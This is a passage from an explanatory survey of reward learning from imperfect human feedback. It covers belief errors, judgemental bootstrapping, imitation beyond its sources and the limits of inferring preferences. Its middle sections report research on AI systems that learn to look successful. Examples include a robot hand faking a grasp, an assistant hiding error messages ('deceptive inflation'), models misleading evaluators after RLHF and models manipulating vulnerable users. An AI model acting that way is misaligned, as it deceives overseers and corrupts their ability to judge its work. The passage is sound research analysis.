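More data of the same kind makes this worse. Under the standard model with β = 1, a person with c = 7 would take the long route on 73% of days, so the probability of taking it 20 days in a row would be 0.2%. After seeing 20 such days, the learner will therefore favour a much larger c. A delivery robot trained on this reward would go more than 6 steps out of its way to avoid the bridge, even if its map showed that the bridge was open.

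A person who has nothing against the bridge but thinks it is closed would take the same walks. A learner could allow for that explanation only if it estimated beliefs along with rewards, as Rane and colleagues' joint method did in the maze with notches.

A person's mistaken belief carries over to their feedback if they judge plans in advance. Someone who wrongly believes a bridge is closed will prefer a plan to go round it over a plan to cross it. If they instead watch a video of a robot crossing, they find out that the bridge is open.

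### A trial with slippery ground

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether people's beliefs about the world change the feedback they give. They ran a randomised trial with 211 participants, most of them undergraduates at Arizona State University. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf who has to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. They never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results whether the ground was slippery.

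The researchers gave all participants the same goal but shaped their understanding in two stages. They showed everyone a grassy world and an icy one, and randomly assigned each person to one of them. As a baseline, they asked how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes, and had each person draw some routes. They then randomly gave each person one of two texts. One described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe, while the other described slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs.

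The best route depends heavily on which text is true. In the researchers' slippery world, each tile next to a hole carries a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it. The penalty is 100 for a fall and 1 for a step, so a single step along the edge has an expected penalty of about 33, which justifies a long detour. If the ground is stable, the detour wastes steps.

After reading the text, participants rated the risk of slipping again from 1 to 5. They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a proposed route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to plan again. The researchers scored this feedback by how close it came to the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the effect that passes through perceived risk.

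| Effect | Grassy world | Icy world |
|---|---|---|
| Safe text, compared with danger text, on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| One standard deviation more perceived risk on cautious feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Safe text on cautious feedback, through perceived risk | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Safe text on cautious feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

Adding the last two rows shows that the text moved people's feedback by about one standard deviation in both worlds. This total is the most secure result, because the researchers assigned the texts at random. The share of the effect that came through beliefs is less certain, because perceived risk was not assigned at random and one rating on a five-point scale measures a belief only roughly. Some participants may also have done what they thought they were meant to do after reading the text, although the researchers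 tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route.

The effects did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not solve the problem. Shaheen and colleagues used a drastic manipulation in a simple world, and they did not train a learner on the feedback. Their result supports the claim in the bridge example that a false belief leads to misleading data. The learner then infers a wrong reward from that data because it assumes the person knows the map.

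Watching the AI act might correct some false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let it try the action that would prove them wrong. For example, someone who wrongly believes a bridge is unsafe and rejects every plan to cross it will not see a robot cross it safely.

### Beliefs about what the AI can do

A person can understand the world correctly and still misjudge the AI. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly but worse if it sometimes swerves. A labeller who sees a clip of the car driving the cliff road safely has to guess how well it will drive after training.

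The standard model leaves out this guess because it adds up only the rewards within each clip. The existing regret-based model instead scores each action by its advantage, which is the expected return from taking the action and then following some policy (a rule for choosing actions), minus the expected return from following that policy throughout. The regret-based model uses the best possible policy. Dandekar and colleagues keep the formula but use the policy the labeller believes the AI will follow.

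Suppose a risky move leads to a state where the AI will either win 1 or lose 1, and a safe move gives 0. The risky move is worth taking only if the AI will win more than half the time. A labeller who assumes flawless play will prefer the risky move, and an AI that learns from this preference but usually loses will score below 0 on average. So labellers should take the AI's abilities into account, provided they judge them accurately.

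Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for a simple case, with noiseless preferences and an AI that learns a separate action for each state. If a labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained AI's expected return falls by at most

δ/(1 − γ),

where γ is again the factor by which later rewards shrink with each step. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5. This is a worst case, in which the AI is in the affected state at every step.

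They also simulated agents on a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs. Each agent made some share of its moves at random, and the labeller's belief about that share could be right or wrong. When half the moves were random, the agent's average return was −7.36 with a labeller who knew this and −8.45 with one who assumed no random moves. The return fell further when the labeller underestimated a good agent. An agent with no random moves earned 7.92 with an accurate labeller and 1.71 with one who assumed that 30% of its moves were random. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested, but an agent with 10% random moves did better when the labeller assumed none.

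The driving study tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. The group that had seen the crash preferred caution more than the group that had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. Ignoring ties, this means that a random member of the crash group would prefer caution more than a random member of the good-driving group about 65% of the time.

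This is weaker evidence than the trial with Elfie. Each group had only 46 people after filtering, the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. Still, one short video shifted preferences between clips unrelated to the video. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing labellers representative examples of what the AI currently does, and warn that someone could use a misleading selection to manipulate labellers.

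### Rewarding the appearance of success

People may also be wrong about what the AI has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp, so the evaluators approved it. They meant to reward grasping, but their approval reinforced holding the hand in front of the ball. Showing evaluators more will not always prevent such errors, because a person may see every line of an attempted mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

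Lang and colleagues worked out what happens when evaluators see only part of events. They replace the true return in the standard model with the return the evaluator expects, given the observations o and o′:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])).

The learner still uses the standard formula, so what it recovers is how good events look to the evaluator.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time and a working installation is worth 6. A failure with an error message is worth −5. A hidden failure is worse, at −7, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried to install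 the software, which is worth 0. The evaluator therefore values an empty log at −0.7.

| Policy | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hide errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−7) = −0.5 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = 2.65 |

Training on this feedback favours hiding errors. It would stop doing so only if an evaluator who saw an empty log thought a hidden failure was more than 71% likely.

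The evaluator may have reached the 10% by sound reasoning. After long experience with assistants that rarely hid anything, an ideal reasoner would give the same answer. The feedback would be right on average if the evaluator reasoned ideally, understood the environment and knew exactly how the assistant behaves, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

Their general result follows from a simple identity. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value to the evaluator. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

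J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose the policy that feedback favours has a lower true value J than the best policy but a higher apparent value J_obs. Then its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ must be lower, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ that makes the policy look better "deceptive inflation", as when an assistant hides errors. They call a fall in E⁻ that lowers true value "overjustification". For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message, an assistant with a suspicious evaluator may fill the log with unwanted details.

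A learner may be unable to recover the true return even if it knows exactly what the evaluator sees and believes. For example, when an assistant installs software successfully, the log is the same whether or not the assistant added a command to hide errors. From comparisons of logs, the learner can therefore infer only the average value the evaluator places on the two cases, and more data will not let it work out the value of each.

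Sometimes raters lack information about what will happen later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome, such as whether a television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. A language model stood in for the customers during training, and 200 people then tested the trained assistants.

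| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

A customer who bought nothing scored 0 for usefulness, and the first assistant's average score was below 0, so using it was on average worse than not shopping. People's immediate ratings barely reflected this, and a developer who collected only those ratings would have thought the two assistants were about equally good.

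### Does training on feedback make people worse judges?

Training that rewards whatever looks right may make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. To test this, Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers from before and after feedback training, on questions where the researchers knew the correct answers. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, while the model argued for one of them. In the other, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

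| Task and source of reward | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved more of the model's answers in all three cases, but its answers were correct hardly more often than before. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become lazier. They usually checked programs with a few simple tests. After training, wrong programs tended to pass those tests and were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model on whether its answers were correct, it improved and its wrong answers fooled people far less often.

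Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the reading experiments. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model that they let reason before answering. They also gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model but kept the original cuts, accuracy stayed near chance.

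Wen's team defended the setup as realistic in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argued that many companies also cut long inputs, and that real judges have no time to check a long article. The second point has some merit, because a judge who can't check the source is a standard case of missing information. But if the model can't see the source either, it has no way to learn to be right, so training can improve almost nothing except persuasion. We can therefore infer little from the reading results about how large the effect would be in a well-built system. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations.

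The programming result is more reliable. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward there came from simple tests that imitated human checking. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised evaluators' satisfaction with a model but made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more common in a shopping task. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated users' approval. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total, while behaving well with everyone else.

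Training can also make people better judges if the reward favours work that is easy to check. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained one model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model would accept, and another to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would also accept. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the first model's solutions and less accurate at checking the second's.

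## What imitation removes and what it keeps

A trained system does not always reproduce the wrong answers in its training data. A model that imitates a judge can even be more accurate than the judge. Psychologists found this long before anyone trained a language model.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg could check the ratings because every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis.

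For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's own ratings. This is imitation learning with only 11 weights and no diagnoses in the training data. Yet 25 of the 29 models matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate than its psychologist in 72% of comparisons.

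Goldberg's explanation is that a tired or distracted psychologist will rate the same profile differently on different occasions. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only reduce accuracy. The weighted sum gives the same profile the same rating every time. It also has too few weights to reproduce each fluctuation, so fitting it to hundreds of ratings averages the fluctuations out. Psychologists call this method judgemental bootstrapping.

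### When the copy beats the judge

The copy also loses something, because a weighted sum can't express every pattern an expert might notice. Paul Meehl, who collected the data, had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns across the scores. An equation from the lens model, a framework that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows when the gain is larger than the loss:

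r = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

- r is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses.
- R_e is the predictability of the diagnoses, meaning how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores correlates with them.
- R_s is the predictability of the judge, meaning how well a weighted sum of the scores correlates with the judge's ratings. It is below 1 if the judge is inconsistent or uses patterns that a weighted sum can't express.
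- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge weights the scores in the best way.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices real patterns that a weighted sum misses.

The equation comes from splitting both the diagnoses and the ratings into a part that a weighted sum of the scores can predict and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the scores, so the correlation between diagnoses and ratings has only two terms, one for the predictable parts and one for the remainders.

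Now replace the judge with the model. The model is itself a weighted sum, so its R_s is 1 and the second term disappears. G stays the same, because the model uses the weights fitted to the judge. The model's accuracy is therefore

r_model = G·R_e.

Subtracting the judge's accuracy from this shows that the model is better when

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) > C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

The left side is what the judge loses by departing from the weighted sum, and the right side is what the judge gains from patterns the sum can't express. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. The left side is then 0.072 and the right side 0.046, so the model outperforms the judge by about 0.03.

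The model can be more accurate than the person it imitates even when a weighted sum is the wrong kind of formula. Goldberg describes an experiment in which people learned a rule that combined the size, shape and colour of objects in a complicated way. By the end of training, one person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers. A weighted sum fitted to that person's answers reached 0.89.

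### What is left after averaging

Goldberg also tried averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which is another way to remove random error, and then fitted a model to the average.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
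| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling individual psychologists, and modelling the average added nothing. Averaging cancels most of the random error, because when one psychologist carelessly rates a patient too high, another rates the same patient too low. R_s rises from 0.77 for one psychologist to 0.89 for the average. A model of the average therefore has little noise left to remove, and it discards some valid patterns.

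The model of the average always gives the same answer to the same profile, but it reaches only 0.33 when the same 11 scores could give 0.46. The whole gap comes from G, which is 0.72 instead of 1. Even as a group, the psychologists put the wrong weights on the scores, and adding more psychologists with the same training would probably not correct this systematic error. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

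Knowing which psychologists to copy would help, since the most accurate one scored 0.39 and the model of that psychologist scored higher. But Goldberg found no relationship between a psychologist's accuracy and how closely their ratings followed a weighted sum, since a psychologist can apply bad weights consistently.

### Does the copy recover the judge's real policy?

These results suggest that each judge may have a sound policy but follow it unreliably, and that imitation recovers the policy. The copy would then approximate the ideal-inference answer. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this by replacing the weights in the models of the psychologists with random ones. He kept the signs, so a score that points towards psychosis still counted towards it. Over 10,000 sets of random weights, the average correlation with the diagnosis was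 0.30, compared with 0.31 for the models of the psychologists and 0.34 for equal weights. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five studies he compared this way.

So the models do well mainly because they are consistent and because people know whether each piece of information should raise or lower a prediction. Imitation preserves that knowledge, but there is little sign that people also have a finely tuned policy beneath the noise in their judgements.

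Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found much the same in hiring, using three datasets on 847 candidates for management jobs. Trained assessors had rated each candidate on seven qualities and combined these ratings into an overall score. Random positive weights, kept the same for every candidate, reliably predicted later job performance better than the assessors' overall scores did. In two of the three datasets, the assessors did about as well as a simulated judge who drew new random weights for every candidate.

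Sometimes an overall judgement contains almost no useful information. Dawes describes a study in which doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived. A formula that used the recorded features did predict survival, so the doctors had seen the relevant facts but failed to combine them into a useful rating. Training a system only on the ratings would have discarded the useful information in the recorded features.

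### How large is the gain?

Later reviews found that models of judges usually beat the judges by a modest amount. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task environments in 78 papers. Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and their models' averaged 0.64. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback, since people rarely get any in real life. Across 52 tasks and 1,110 models, the average gain in correlation was 0.07, and the model did better than the judges in 42 of the tasks. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, which would make sense if novices are less consistent, but Kaufmann and Wittmann did not find clear evidence that expertise matters. Correcting for measurement error increased their estimates of the gain.

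A recent experiment shows more directly which errors remain. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one American, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere. Some participants, chosen at random, could also look at a model of the temperatures in a large American city of their choice. The researchers then replaced each person's 12 estimates for a city with a smooth curve fitted to them.

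| Group | Average error of the estimates | Reduction from using the curve |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 16.1°F | 0.75°F |
| Could see an American city | 12.7°F | 0.63°F |

Overall, the curve removed about 5% of the error. It helped most with cities in the southern hemisphere and had no clear effect with American ones. If someone's estimate for May is oddly low compared with April and June, the curve will pull it up. But if they forget that July is winter in Sydney, their estimates will form a smooth curve that peaks in the wrong half of the year, and fitting another one will change very little. Seeing an American city's temperatures lowered the average error by 3.4°F, several times as much as the curve did, because it gave people information they lacked.

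### Why exact imitation stops at the best contributor

Goldberg's models give one number for each profile, roughly the psychologist's average rating. Language models instead learn how probable each answer is and then usually pick one at random according to those probabilities. A model that has learned the probabilities perfectly will therefore make people's mistakes as often as people do.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that such a model can't beat the best of the people it learned from. Suppose that k people contribute data, that person i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y | x), and that each question goes to one of them at random. With unlimited data, the learner ends up with the average of their probabilities:

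f(y | x) = (1/k) · [f_1(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)].

Its expected score is then the average of the k people's scores, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

Developers can change this after training by adjusting a setting called the temperature (τ). The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ gets closer to 0, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the good move, while the others split between three blunders, at 20% each. At τ = 1 the model plays the good move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it does so 57% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 more than 99% of the time.

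Low temperature therefore acts as a vote among the people in the data, in which the most common answer wins. The good move won here with 40% because the blunders were scattered across different moves. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can beat every contributor at a low enough temperature if and only if always giving the most common answer would beat every contributor. This condition holds for a single expert whose only errors are random slips, and for a group in which each member knows one area and guesses at random elsewhere.

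### A test on chess players

To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating, then measured its strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program.

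At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore rated about 500 points above the best players in its training data, and should score about 95% against them. At a temperature of 1, neither model did better than the best players in its training data, as the proof predicts.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them removes the blunders.

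The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was less varied, and they did find that players' choices in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If so, the 1500-rated players mostly lack the same skills, and a vote among them can't supply those skills. This explanation is plausible but not established, because variety and skill changed together in the chess data. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the removal of errors and say that it gives no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

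### Denoising, selection and generalisation

An imitator can surpass its sources by means other than voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three routes in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*: denoising, selection and generalisation. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote short texts about invented people, places and things. Because the facts were fictional, the language models trained on these texts could not have learned them elsewhere.

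Denoising is the vote described above, and it requires people's errors to be independent. In the experiment, each expert knew a random subset of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, because about 20 experts had the right answer to any given question and the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as one expert.

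A vote can fail when people share misconceptions, which Abreu and colleagues point out they often do. Selection can still work if people write more about the subjects they understand. Suppose a test has equal numbers of legal and medical questions. A lawyer answers every legal question correctly and every medical question wrongly, and a doctor does the reverse, so each scores 50%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal answers in the training data and the doctor wrote 90% of the medical ones, a model that imitates the data exactly scores 90%, even at a temperature of 1. This doesn't contradict Zhang's proof, which assumed that everyone is equally likely to answer each question.

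For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that an exact imitator can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0.

Here r_a(x) is how well expert a does on question x, g(a | x) is the probability that an answer to x in the data came from a, and E is the average over test questions. The condition is that experts who do better on a question also tend to have written more of the answers to it.

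In the experiment on selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and varied how strongly experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy also rose as the experts wrote less about things they didn't know. However, the researchers generated each expert's false beliefs separately, so the experts did not share misconceptions. The experiment shows that specialisation helps, but it is a weak test of whether specialisation can overcome an error that most people share.

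Generalisation covers questions that no single contributor can answer. If one person knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born, a model that has learned both facts might work out where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both steps. They then tested it on questions whose two steps were known by different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and its score rose with the number of two-step examples in training. When the model could write out the intermediate step first, it got more than 60% right. Each step then requires only a fact that some expert knew, so the task becomes one of selection.

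Generalisation is the most useful of the three for recovering ideal reasoning, because the model draws a conclusion that nobody in the data had drawn. But it was the least reliable in these experiments, and the conclusions depended on facts that contributors had stated correctly. The taxonomy doesn't cover discovering skills that no contributor had.

### A thousand clips

Suppose people watch 1,000 clips of a room and say whether there is a cat in it. In 800 clips the view is clear, and each judge makes a random mistake 10% of the time. In the other 200 there is no cat, but a shadow that looks like one misleads 70% of judges.

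| Clips | One judge gets right | The most common answer gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 800 clear | 720 | 800 |
| 200 with a shadow | 60 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 800 (80%) |

A model that imitates these judges exactly will score 78%, as they do. At a low temperature it will score 80%, but it will be right on every clear clip and wrong on every clip with a shadow, where a single judge would be right 30% of the time. Its answers on the shadowed clips will also be completely consistent, so asking twice would not reveal the problem.

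Once the learner has found the majority answer, more data of the same kind can't help, because it only confirms that 70% of people see a cat in the shadow. More labels can even make the result worse. If five judges label each clip independently and the learner takes the majority for each clip separately, it is right 82.6% of the time, because on about 33 of the shadow clips at least three of the five happen to be right. With hundreds of judges per clip, these lucky majorities disappear and the score falls to 80%.

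Whether the copy also misses the ideal-inference answer depends on why people are wrong. If nothing in the clip distinguishes the shadow from a cat, an ideal reasoner may be misled too. But if a careful viewer could tell from the angle of the light that it is a shadow, the ideal-inference answer is "no cat", and imitation fails to recover it. A vote would also have kept the base-rate neglect in the experiment by Esponda and colleagues, because most subjects began with that error.

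Selection could correct the model's answers on the shadow clips. Suppose the same 30% of judges always recognise the shadow. If each of them labelled more than 2.33 times as many of these clips as each other judge, the correct label would become the most common one, and the low-temperature model would be right on all 1,000 clips. Developers who assign clips to judges at random rule this out. A model might also have learned about shadows from another source, which a later section discusses.

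The labels do contain a hint, since judges split 70 to 30 on the shadow clips and 90 to 10 on the clear ones, but the split doesn't show which side is right. If the data also included clips of a real cat half hidden behind a chair, 70% of judges might say "cat" there too, and this time they would be right. The proportions would be the same in both cases, so the learner would need some information about when people go wrong to treat them differently.

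## Correcting judgements by modelling the errors

One way to give a learner that information is to describe how people err. The person who answered 0.95 after seeing a cat on the screen was neglecting base rates. A learner with a description of this error, and with the person's starting estimate of 0.30 for the chance of a cat, could treat the 0.95 as their estimate of the camera's accuracy and calculate that they would have answered 0.89 without the error.

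Researchers have mostly tried this approach to infer people's goals. They model how a person with given goals would act, including the mistakes they would make, and use the model to infer the goals from the person's actions.

### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015 Christiano asked whether this could work even without practical obstacles. In his "easy goal inference problem", a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Watching the person for longer can't help, because the table already contains everything they would do. Christiano nevertheless considered the problem wide open.

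Making predictions more accurate is the usual way to improve a model, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces the person. To do better, a system needs a description of human error that identifies which parts of the behaviour to discard, so Christiano called this description "the main affair". Simple descriptions, such as random noise around good choices, can be close enough for driving, but he doubted that they would be adequate for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that there is always a good way to decide what counts as an error, since the most principled account of what a human brain optimises might be reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone wants.

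### Four explanations of one walk

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a table of what a person does in each situation isn't enough to determine their preferences. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) equals the policy π in the table.

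Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, so any behaviour is compatible with any goal. This holds because p can ignore the reward function and always return π.

The person in the earlier example walks 10 steps to work because they wrongly believe that the bridge on the 4-step route is closed. The table below gives the natural explanation, followed by three degenerate pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct.

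| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well, but believes the bridge is closed | Prefers a short walk | Mention that the bridge is open |
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Keep the person on the long route |
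| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Get the person off the long route |

All four pairs make the same predictions in every situation. This includes what the person would do after hearing that the bridge is open, because the table covers that case too. The pairs differ only in what they imply would be good for the person.

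### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and showed that choosing the simplest explanation fails here.

Suppose the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour is a million bits long. Any pair that fits the behaviour must be at least about that long, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour. Turning that program into a degenerate pair takes only a short extra instruction, perhaps 100 bits, so the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as a fitting pair can be.

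The reward function in the third pair of the table is less complex than it may seem beside "prefers a short walk", because it doesn't need to store a list of the right action for every situation. Its program can contain the natural explanation as a subroutine, run it to compute what the person would do, and award one point for doing that.

The natural explanation, by contrast, has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. If this makes it 50 bits longer than a degenerate pair, and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, it is about a quadrillion times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the natural explanation is more complex, but do not prove it. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of the bias would have to include its exact strength and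 why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and change their minds depending on how the question is worded, so the behaviour alone may not determine which parts count as mistakes.

A second result does not depend on that argument. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a model of a person who wants what they avoid but always chooses badly. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair fits the same behaviour with a program of nearly the same length. A preference for simplicity therefore can't even distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

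### From goals to beliefs

The theorem concerns goals, but the argument behind its first part also works for beliefs about the world. A person's world model takes the place of the reward function, and whatever process turns that world model into answers takes the place of the planner. For any world model, there is a process that ignores it and returns the person's actual answers.

The camera example has this problem. Someone who answers 0.95 may think the starting chance of a cat is 0.30 but neglect it, or may reason perfectly from a starting chance of 0.50, since 0.475/(0.475 + 0.025) is also 0.95. Ideal inference would give 0.89 for the first person and 0.95 for the second. Asking about the starting chance separately would help only if we assume that people report it correctly. Reversal also carries over, at least for yes-or-no questions, because someone who believed the opposite of everything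 and always reported the opposite of what they believed would give the same answers as someone who reported the original beliefs correctly.

One advantage of beliefs over goals is that researchers can sometimes control them, as Esponda and colleagues did by telling their subjects the base rate and the accuracy. Researchers can also give someone a task with a known aim, but they can't assign a person's deeper values in the same way.

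Every practical method therefore uses assumptions from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They infer that people share some of them, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The proposals below differ mainly in their assumptions.

### Assuming a short list of errors

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for two errors: false beliefs and giving in to temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, someone choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they compare 3.23 with 3.44 and prefer to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day comes, they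 take the $100 after all.

A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does. In the paper's example, naive Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Sophisticated Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

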